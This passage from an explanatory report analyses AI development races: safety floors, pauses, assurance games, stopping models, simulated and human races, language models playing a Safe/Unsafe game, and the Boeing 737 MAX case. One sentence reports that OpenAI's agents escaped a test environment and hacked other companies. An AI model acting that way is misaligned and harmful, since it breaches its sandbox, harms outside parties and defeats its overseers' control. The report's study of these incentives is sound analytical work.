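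| Pause on capability research | All later capabilities | Sales and the purchase of more chips |
| Monthly limit on risk | Whatever would exceed the limit | Anything that assessors consider safe enough |

A waiting period before release is like a fixed cost, except that it adds time instead of expense. If every developer has to wait three months, one that finishes a month before its rivals still reaches the market a month before them. In Gan's model, only differences in arrival dates affect the odds of winning, so a racing developer would still require an 8.3% cut in hazard before it accepted another month of delay.

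A required three-month wait before release would not necessarily make new models appear less often. A developer that finishes a model every four months can train the next one while the last is waiting. Customers would get each model three months later, but they would still get a new one every four months. The developer can also use the waiting model for its own research, so if the main prize is AI that improves itself, the wait barely affects the race to build it. The wait also does nothing to prevent accidents inside the company before release.

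Unlike a waiting period, a test that developers can fail gives them a reason to work carefully, because failing delays release. This requires an evaluator with the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed US framework with a mandatory government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a model, and a developer could release it after a deadline even if the evaluation was unfinished. Under these rules, an understaffed agency would delay developers without learning much about their models.

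The AI Futures Project suggests letting developers sell a new model immediately but barring them from using it for AI research until, for example, nine months after its training. This rule would constrain developers most when progress was fastest. It addresses the fear that a lead could compound, because the leader would have to wait before using its best model to widen the gap.

A pause on capability research goes further, since it covers models that a company uses only internally. But developers can make up much of the lost time. Under Gan's catch-up formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff period moves the end of takeoff to month 23.2, a delay of only about five months. The delay is shorter than the pause because computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so the developer resumes with four times as much. The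 AI Futures Project also notes that companies might generate training data in advance and could keep making their existing models cheaper to run.

Whether the catch-up is dangerous depends on what makes AI dangerous. In Gan's extreme case, where safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because the developer waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk. These results assume that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the danger from training stronger models. If the danger grows faster, the rush after a pause could cancel out the benefit.

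Other speed limits can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In the same extreme case, limiting research to 7.7% of computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points, and the rule on older models raises it by 16.8, because both rules only lengthen the time people spend with dangerous systems. The rule on older models is worse because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the systems are most dangerous. A safety floor that takes computing power only from customers would do no harm here, because it would not change the pace.

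A shared safety requirement could take the form of a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a cap of 1% existential risk per company per month, enforced by independent assessors. A developer that wanted to go faster would first have to make its systems safer, so competition would reward safety work. But the assessors would have to judge a risk that nobody knows how to measure, and the companies would press them for low estimates.

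The length of the delay would also be unpredictable. Gan calculates that a developer under a similar limit would fall 25 months behind its full-speed schedule if safety research turned out half as productive as the main scenario assumes, and 52 months behind if it turned out a quarter as productive.

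## Would developers slow down if each knew the others were bound?

Some heads of AI companies say they would rather go slowly if their rivals did too. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but "would require some coordination", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wished for five to ten years instead of the one or two he expected. When the moderator said he could just slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology and that it was hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". He added that without chip sales to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that the two of them could work it out.

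When asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in, Hassabis replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

If the executives mean this, developers may already want restraint and only need to know that the others are holding back. A floor that binds everyone might give them that assurance.

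### How an assurance game differs from a prisoner's dilemma

The earlier example of two developers choosing their speed was a prisoner's dilemma in which each fast developer added 2.5 of expected harm for both. It becomes a different game if the danger depends only on the most advanced system, so that the first developer to go fast causes the full harm of 5 and the second adds nothing. A fast developer still takes 4 from a slow one.

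| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slow** | 7, 7 | −2, 6 |
| **A goes fast** | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

If B goes slow, A does better by going slow too, getting 7 instead of 6. If B goes fast, A does better by going fast, getting 2 instead of −2. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both go slow and one where both go fast. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. If A were certain that B would go slow, A would go slow too, even without the threat of a fine, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would still race.

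A does need to be fairly sure that B will go slow, though. If A thinks the probability of that is *p*, its expected payoff is 7*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from going slow and 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from going fast, so going slow is better only if *p* is above 80%. In general, *p* has to exceed 4 (the amount a fast developer takes from a slow one) divided by the harm. If the harm were 8, *p* would only have to exceed 50%. If the harm were below 4, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again, and A would do better by going fast even if it were certain that B would go slow.

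A safety floor could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the developers were already racing. If they were, a floor that cut the harm from 5 to 3 would raise each developer's payoff from 2 to 4. But if they had trusted each other and were both going slow, the same floor would give each a reason to speed up, and each one's payoff would fall from 7 to 4.

The same reasoning gives a probability of catastrophe above which a developer would prefer that nobody build AGI to building it alone. This threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* the loss from catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. A developer that puts the risk at 12% would then hold back if it were sure its rivals would too, but one that puts it at 8% would not.

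### Do the payoffs already favor restraint?

The best evidence that developers would slow down if each knew the others were bound is how many people inside the companies have asked for a way to do so. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it.

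One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in an assurance game because each player holds back only if it expects the other to.

On September 12, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

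Such statements are weaker evidence than they look, because developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a rule that slowed them all. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and Transformer both treat the executives' remarks as signs of a prisoner's dilemma. Even Hassabis's "I think so" is consistent with either game. The games differ in what a developer would do if its rivals had slowed down and it could keep going fast without being caught.

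Anthropic's conditions for a pause suggest that it expects some rivals to cheat. In a June 2026 post, the company wrote that a pause would require that each developer "can verify that the others have actually stopped" (quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*). It also wanted to be sure that no bad actor could use a slowdown "to jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A developer with the payoffs in the table above would not want to jump ahead of a slow rival. Anthropic may have those payoffs itself but doubt that others do.

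Developers' conduct would be better evidence than their statements, but there are few examples. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked other companies, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI stopped without any assurance from its rivals, but it was responding to its own accident rather than to anyone else's restraint.

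Critics doubt the companies will go much further. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* argues that the deliberately vague wording of Anthropic's post shows that companies will not lead a slowdown. Fortune (2026) considered a joint pause unlikely because three of the main developers were preparing to go public. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, report that OpenAI has since put off its listing while it continues its safety work. They also point out that the leading companies could, in theory, slow down at any time.

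The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. If the danger from such software is small, developers have no reason of their own to match a rival's restraint.

The harm can also be large without producing an assurance game. In Gan's model, developers would speed up again if their rivals slowed down, even with a 75% risk of catastrophe, partly because each causes only a third of the hazard. Assurance works best when one racing developer is enough to endanger everyone. Stopping then achieves little unless all the others stop too, and the last developer to stop removes the whole danger.

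### How far would two firms go before they stopped?

Danger grows as technology advances, so a race can begin as a prisoner's dilemma and later become an assurance game. Fudenberg and Koh model a race of this kind. Two identical firms advance at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of catastrophe depends only on the more advanced firm, and it comes from developing technology, not from using it. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits, but once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

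Suppose a firm earns 10 a year and its rival has just stopped. Another year of development would raise the firm's profit by 0.5 a year, or 5%, but would put all of its future profit at risk. The firm continues if the hazard is 4.5% a year and stops if it is 5.5%. In general, a firm stops when the proportional gain in profit from further development no longer exceeds the hazard. The interest rate doesn't matter, because it affects the value of the gain and the loss equally.

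Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the firms can see each other stop, the most advanced technology ends up between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The firms go at least that far because a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance and may strengthen it.

When two firms are level, the upper point is where each would stop if the other did too. If one stopped earlier, its rival would carry on and pull ahead. At the upper point, the rival would gain nothing by carrying on alone, so it would stop as soon as it saw the first firm stop. Both firms know this, so neither goes further. The argument also works for more than two firms.

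The upper point can be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, technology raises the value of a firm's market at a rate of 30% per unit of time. A firm that is level with its rival also gains at a rate of 50% by taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 40%. The table, calculated from their formulas, adds the limit the two firms would choose if they could bind themselves to a common one. The numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI.

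| Where development stops | Time spent developing | Hazard at that point | Total risk by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common limit | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Monopolist's stopping point | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper point | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

The common limit comes first because two firms that advance together take no market share from each other, so only the 30% counts. Without a binding limit, each firm also counts the 50% it hopes to take from the other. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh calculate for this case, both firms go all the way to the upper point. They run a 78% risk, compared with 22% under a binding limit, even though each can see exactly what the other is doing and would stop if that were worthwhile.

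### What if news is slow or a rival might never stop?

A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the hazard continues during that time. Fudenberg and Koh study this in an example where the firms have already passed the upper point and would both rather stop together. The hazard is 1, so a catastrophe comes after one unit of time on average. The next table covers the case where news that a rival has stopped takes two units of time to arrive on average. It gives the value of each outcome to a firm as a multiple of the firm's current profit per unit of time.

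| Outcome | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Neither ever stops | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Stopping first is better than racing until the catastrophe, so one firm will eventually stop. But stopping second is even better, so each firm waits for the other. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news travels fast enough, the expected delay is short and shrinks roughly in proportion to the time news takes, because a firm gains little by holding out if its rival will soon notice. In this example, if news takes more than 15 units on average, stopping first is worth less than racing. Both firms might still stop together, but there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops.

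A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it learned. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", though a developer that didn't believe in the hazard would behave the same way. The outcome then depends on how much the firm trusts its rival, meaning the probability it gives to the rival being rational. When news takes two units of time on average to arrive, their formulas give three zones.

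If trust is below 8.7%, no rational firm ever stops, and catastrophe is certain. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, two rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17.4%, a firm would gain by stopping first if it thought its rational rival was still racing, so the two can't both be certain to race forever. At 50% trust, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most 4.4%.

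These thresholds are low because racing in the example is nearly suicidal, and stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If racing were less dangerous, firms would need to trust each other much more.

Faster news can do harm. Suppose trust is 8.3%. If news takes three units on average, two rational firms can stop together. If it takes one unit, they always race to ruin. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and they can't both be certain to race forever. Firms fail to stop in the one-unit case because a firm that expects its rival to stop on a certain day can keep going and wait for confirmation. Waiting is too dangerous when news takes three units, but it carries little risk when news takes one, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Below about 4.7% trust, even instant news doesn't help.

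Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous, but in their model the information is about capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know each other's capabilities as long as both are running, but they don't learn when a rival has stopped.

### How do equal safety costs affect the decision to stop?

Fudenberg and Koh leave out safety costs, so this example extends their model. The firm again earns 10 a year and could add 0.5 by developing for another year, but now a floor imposes the same safety cost on it and its rival. The table shows the highest hazard at which the firm would keep developing, assuming a 10% interest rate where the rate affects the result.

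| Safety cost | Profit after stopping | Gain from another year | Firm stops if hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 20% of profit | 8 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 2 a year, permanently | 8 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| 2 a year, only while developing | 10 | 0.5 | 3% |

A cost proportional to profit doesn't change the firm's decision, because it reduces the gain and the profit at risk by the same share. A permanent fixed cost makes the firm less willing to stop, because it still gains 0.5 from going further but has only 8 to lose instead of 10. At a hazard of 5.5%, the firm goes further when it would have stopped without the floor.

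This effect is small for a rich developer. If it earned 100 and could gain 5, a fixed cost of 2 would raise the limit only from 5% to 5.1%. The effect is larger for a developer whose safety costs take up much of its profit, which may be the one that would be harmed most by falling behind.

A cost that ends when development ends has the opposite effect, because the developer saves money by stopping. Testing new models is such a cost, and so is safety research that a developer has to match to its capability research. Security for models already on sale is not, because the developer has to keep paying for it after development ends.

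A floor should also make development safer, which moves the stopping point outward. In the example with the 78% risk, a floor that halved the hazard at every level of technology would move the upper point from 3.5 to 5.2, and the total risk by then would rise to 83%. The firms would still stop only when the hazard reached 0.8, so they would go through an extra stretch of development at lower hazards and then face all the hazards they would have faced without the floor.

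Competition is only part of the reason, because firms that care only about profit use added safety to go further. With the hazard halved, even the two firms' best common limit would move outward, and the total risk there would rise from 22% to 39%. In Gan's model, developers offset only about a quarter of the benefit of extra safety work, but their race has a finish line, unlike the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If AI development had a natural end, or if firms ran out of profitable improvements, the floor would work better.

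Lower hazard also raises the trust in rivals that firms need before they give up the race, because racing is less dangerous. If a floor cut the hazard from 1 to 0.6 in the example with slow news, rational firms would race until catastrophe whenever trust was below 38%, rather than 8.7%.

### Which assumptions have to hold?

This result assumes that stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a hazard that persists after everyone has stopped, for example because the systems already built remain dangerous. A firm then stops when its proportional gain is no more than the yearly rise in the hazard divided by the sum of the interest rate and the hazard. A severe hazard that is no longer rising can't stop the race, because firms would face it whether or not they stopped.

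This can reverse the effect of a floor. With an interest rate of 5% and a hazard of 5% that rises by one percentage point a year, a firm continues if it can gain more than 10%. If a floor takes three points off the hazard at every level, the threshold rises to 14.3% because the firm has more of a future to protect, so a firm that could gain 12% now stops. If the floor instead halves both the hazard and its yearly rise, the threshold falls to 6.7% and the firm continues for longer.

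Fudenberg and Koh's model also assumes that stopping is permanent. They note that if firms could start again, threats to resume might support an earlier stop than the model predicts, or might keep the race going past the upper point. In practice, an AI developer could reverse any pause, which Irving (2026) counts as an advantage in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. A developer could stop training on its own, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. Going first would then be much less risky than in the model, but rivals would have less reason to believe that the developer had really stopped.

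The result assumes that the danger comes from the leader alone. If a close second adds to it, a firm that drops out makes the race safer for those left, and Fudenberg and Koh suspect that this could encourage them to race for longer. The result also assumes that the firms agree on how large the hazard is, which AI developers don't, and that they can't slow down without stopping, since the model has only one speed.

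### What could a floor tell developers about one another?

A floor can provide assurance only if developers can see that their rivals are complying and if complying means stopping. Most current proposals fail the second condition. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want independent tests of models before release and a body that certifies compliance. A developer deciding whether to stop needs to know whether its rival is already training something stronger, but a certificate would show only that the rival's new product had passed.

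Compliance with a binding rule is also poor evidence of what a rival would do if free to choose. A developer that would never stop voluntarily obeys an enforced floor just as a cautious one does, so a firm that trusted its rival at 10% before the floor should still trust it at 10% afterwards. Voluntary steps are more informative. Suppose a rational developer would always admit inspectors that the law didn't require, and a reckless one would do so half the time. Seeing a rival admit them should then raise trust from 10% to about 18%. In the example with slow news, that increase would move the firms from the middle zone to the highest one.

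A floor could do more if it required developers to report large training runs and let inspectors check how they used their chips. Rivals would then learn within days or weeks that a developer had stopped. The example with 8.3% trust shows that somewhat faster news can be worse than slow news, so a weak reporting rule might only encourage developers to wait for one another.

The law could also remove the waiting by setting a date or a level of capability at which everyone had to stop. Experts told Nolan that developers want government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In the example with slow news, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, while stopping first is worth 3.2. But a rule requiring everyone to stop together is a limit on development, and safety floors as usually proposed don't include one.

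Without a public record of training runs, each developer has to judge for itself whether its rivals have stopped. Irving thinks that promises to pause if others do are harder to get than their supporters assume, because the evidence about rivals would be ambiguous and companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence. A public record would give a company's board clearer evidence, but it would help only if the developer would rather stop than race alone. Otherwise, a developer that learned its rival had stopped would take the lead.

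## What do simulated races and experiments show?

Nobody can rerun the AI race under different rules, so researchers have studied simplified versions of it with simulated developers, paid volunteers and language models. In every version, a careless developer saves the cost of safety work and moves faster. Equal costs would remove the saving but not the speed advantage. None of the studies tested equal costs, but the simulated race is simple enough that we can work out what they would do.

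### A race between Safe and Unsafe

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, designed the game on which the later studies build. Two developers race to complete *W* steps and win a prize *B*. In each round, a developer chooses Safe, which costs *c* and moves it one step, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The market also pays *b* in every round, and the developers share it in proportion to their speeds. Each round therefore pays a developer:

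| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

In the main example, *b* is 4, *c* is 1 and *s* is 1.5, so Safe pays 1 or 0.6 and Unsafe pays 2.4 or 2. A developer that always plays Unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, including the prize. If it plays Unsafe only half the time, it runs half that risk. (The full model adds a chance that an Unsafe developer is caught and loses the round's income. The calculations here leave this out.)

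Suppose the race takes 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. Two Safe developers finish together and split the prize, which gives each 50 per round on top of its 1 from the market. An Unsafe developer with a Safe rival finishes after only 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 per round. If the risk of disaster is 60%, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
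|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 61 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers end up with 30.8 instead of 51.

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, which does not assume that developers work out the best strategy. In their simulation, 100 virtual developers meet in pairs, tend to copy those that earn more, and occasionally try something else at random. The behavior that earns more against a rival equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe tends to take over. Here Safe earns 25.8 on this measure and Unsafe earns 45.9, so Unsafe spreads.

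When the prize is much larger than the market income, the outcome depends only on the risk and the speed advantage:

| Risk of disaster | With *s* = 1.5 | What spreads | What pays developers more if all do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 − 1/(3*s*) | Above 78% | Safe | Safe |
| Between the two limits | 33–78% | Unsafe | Safe |
| Below 1 − 1/*s* | Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Regulation has a clear purpose only in the middle zone, where the developers' choices leave them all worse off. When the risk in that zone is above about 67%, the race is an assurance game, because Safe is the best reply to a Safe rival. Unsafe still spreads even then, because a Safe developer that meets an Unsafe one earns almost nothing.

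With five developers, the middle zone runs from 33% to 94%, because a single careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a disaster wipes out the rival's earnings. This hardly changed the results when the prize was large, because a careful developer that has lost the race has little in earnings to wipe out.

They say speed is better for society in the bottom zone, but they count only the developers' payoffs. Counting harm to anyone outside the race would shrink that zone. The zone also depends on measuring payoffs per round, which makes finishing early valuable even when no developer gains on a rival.

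In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so market income decides the outcome. Safety work takes half of a careful developer's income when its rival is careful too. Developers that start Safe and then copy their rival's last move take over once the risk exceeds about 25%, although all of them would earn more by being Unsafe at any risk below 50%. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking between those two levels. This again makes sense only if the disaster harms nobody but the developers.

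### Penalties and rewards that change speed

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, modelled a race in which careful developers could slow an Unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to share knowledge, but lost some of their own speed by doing so. These penalties reduced Unsafe play in the middle zone even when they slowed the punisher as much as the rival. When they stopped both developers, punishers prevailed throughout that zone, because a developer that never finishes can't win the prize.

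Strong penalties that took little from the developer imposing them also suppressed Unsafe play in the bottom zone, where all the developers would have earned more by going fast. Rewards avoided this problem. A Safe developer could give up some of its own speed to make another Safe one faster. If this added 1 to the other's speed and took 0.5 from the giver's, developers that helped in this way would beat Unsafe ones above a risk of 67%, instead of the 78% that ordinary Safe developers need. But developers that accepted help without giving any did even better, so the helpers stayed rare, and penalties usually worked better in the middle zone. The paper recommends rewards when nobody knows the risk and penalties when it is clearly high.

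In a later model, developers were punished only if they had voluntarily promised to be safe and then broke the promise. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that this greatly reduced Unsafe play in the middle zone without suppressing it where the risk was low.

Unsafe play also depends on who competes with whom. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the developers in networks where a few compete with many rivals and most compete with only a few. Unsafe play fell sharply in almost all conditions, but it hardly changed on a regular grid, where everyone has the same number of rivals. The leading AI companies all compete directly with one another, which is closer to the original game, so this is weak evidence that the race will calm down by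 itself.

### What if Unsafe costs as much as Safe?

None of these models includes a safety floor. To see what equal costs would do, suppose Unsafe also costs 1 per round, which the developer pays even if a disaster follows. An Unsafe developer now pays as much for safety as a Safe one, but it still moves 1.5 times as fast and runs the extra risk.

With a prize of 10,000 and a risk of 60%, the payoff for Unsafe falls from 61 to 60 against a Safe rival, and from 30.8 to 29.8 against an Unsafe one. The payoffs for Safe against the same rivals remain 51 and 0.6, respectively, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The level of risk above which Safe spreads falls only from 77.5% to 76.6%.

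Removing Unsafe's speed advantage has a far larger effect than removing its cost saving. If Unsafe still saved the cost but moved only one step per round, Safe would spread whenever the risk was above 2%. Almost all of the incentive to choose Unsafe in this game comes from the prize, which a developer wins by being faster.

The balance changes when the prize is smaller. The table gives the risk above which Safe spreads in a race of 100 steps. In each cell, the first figure is for races where only Safe developers pay the safety cost, and the second is for races where everyone pays it. For comparison, the two developers earn 400 from the market over 100 rounds.

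| Prize | Unsafe is 1.1 times as fast | 1.5 times | 2 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% → 5% | 64% → 18% | 71% → 29% |
| 100 | 58% → 23% | 68% → 38% | 76% → 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% → 57% | 75% → 68% | 82% → 76% |
| 10,000 | 69% → 68% | 78% → 77% | 83% → 82% |

Equal safety costs greatly help the Safe strategy spread when the prize is small compared with ordinary income, but barely help when the prize is 25 times that income. With a risk of 60% and a speed advantage of 1.5, Safe never spreads at any prize if only Safe developers pay for safety. If all developers pay, Safe spreads as long as the prize is below 460, which is a little more than the market pays over the race.

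Reducing the speed advantage of Unsafe has a limited effect. With a prize of 10,000 and a risk of 70%, Safe spreads only if Unsafe is less than about 17% faster. At a risk of 60%, Safe does not spread however small the speed advantage is, because even a slight lead wins the whole prize, as in the all-pay auction. Small differences in speed would matter less if a developer that came a close second kept a good share of the prize.

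The argument that equal safety costs remove the incentive to race has its strongest support in the race of a million rounds. With equal costs, developers that start Safe and then copy their rival take over at any risk above about 0.4%, compared with 25% without equal costs. There is almost no prize to race for, and skimping on safety no longer saves money.

A floor would probably also make fast development less dangerous, which can backfire. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the risk is 80%. Without a floor, Safe spreads and each developer earns 51. If a floor equalizes costs and cuts the risk to 60%, Unsafe spreads and each earns 29.8. But if the risk starts at 60% and the floor cuts it to 40%, developers play Unsafe with or without the floor, and each one's payoff rises from 30.8 to 45.2.

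### How people played the game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of the race online for money. Participants competed in pairs, each running a company. Choosing Safe moved the company 1 step and choosing Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the simulation. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

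Only a winner, or both players in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was 56% in both groups. They also expected participants' choices in an earlier gambling task to predict how they played the race, but found no significant relationship.

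In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64%. This differed statistically significantly from the other groups in a simple comparison, but the groups' makeup also differed. South Africans were 67 of the 97 participants in the 10% group and only 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the level of risk made no significant difference after the first round.

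These regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern was that participants followed their rivals. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This fits the premise of the equalization argument, that developers skimp on safety because others do. But a rival who chooses Unsafe both saves money and pulls ahead, so we can't tell from the experiment whether participants were responding to the savings or the lead. The payoffs suggest it was the lead, because always skipping the safety cost saves 9 points over an average race of nine rounds, while winning brings 100.

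The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the player's first move was left out of the regression (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be more likely to choose it again.

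Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize to win, so the experiment can't show how much less often participants would have played Unsafe without a race.

### How language models played it

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in August 2026. The table compares how often five of the models chose Unsafe with the rates from the human experiment. The human rates leave out the first round.

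| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two OpenAI models hardly changed their behavior. Over the first five rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for humans. Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round at low risk and in almost none at high risk. The rival's last move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely helped predict what GPT-5 nano did.

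Adding competitors did not have the effect the simulated race predicts. With three, four and five players, GPT-5 nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while GPT-5.4 nano's rate stayed between 84% and 87%. Pham and colleagues caution that the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested this on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among those compared with humans. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time.

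The study is therefore poor evidence about how companies would behave. It is more relevant to a company that lets AI agents make decisions about speed and safety, since the choice of model and a sentence in the prompt could affect those decisions more than the actual risk does.

### An experiment that could test equal costs

The human experiment would need only small changes to test the equalization argument. One group could play the existing game. A second group could pay the safety cost even when they choose Unsafe. A third could avoid the cost by choosing Unsafe, but still move only one step per round.

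In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who does the same ties and gets 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step, with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect 103 points. Charging that player the safety cost lowers the expected score to 102. Removing the extra half step leaves the race tied and lowers it to 56, which is less than the player would get by staying Safe. If people respond to these incentives, the second group should play much like the first, and the third should be far more careful.

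Such an experiment should also change who bears the risk. In the current version, a player who loses the race keeps their market earnings even if the winner suffers a setback, whereas an AI catastrophe could ruin the losers too. Researchers could give both players some money at the start and take it from both if either suffers a setback. Players would then have something to protect by holding back, although the stakes would still be a few pounds.

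## What happened to speed and safety where firms already shared a rule?

People in other fields have raced under shared rules, with much more at stake than in an online game. Boeing hurried to catch up with Airbus even though regulators had to approve both companies' aircraft. Biologists hurry to publish first even though they must all deposit their results in the same public database. There is less evidence about AI developers, who have shared binding rules only since August 2025.

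### Boeing's race with Airbus

An aircraft maker can't sell an airliner until a regulator certifies it as safe. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Airbus answers mainly to a European agency with similar rules, but also needs FAA approval before American airlines can fly its aircraft. Certification is therefore much more like a safety floor than any current AI law.

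Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its best-selling jet, in 2010. Boeing responded in 2011 with the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two new aircraft until they crashed, killing 346 people.

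The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with the A320neo. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The program's general manager told investigators that "the value of a day" was one of the program's mantras.

Some of this pressure reduced the safety margin above the required minimum. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of simulator work. In 2013, an engineer proposed a computer-based speed indicator, like the one on Boeing's 787, that pilots could check against the measured speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have forced airlines to train pilots in a simulator.

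In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing did not tell the FAA about this finding and was not required to.

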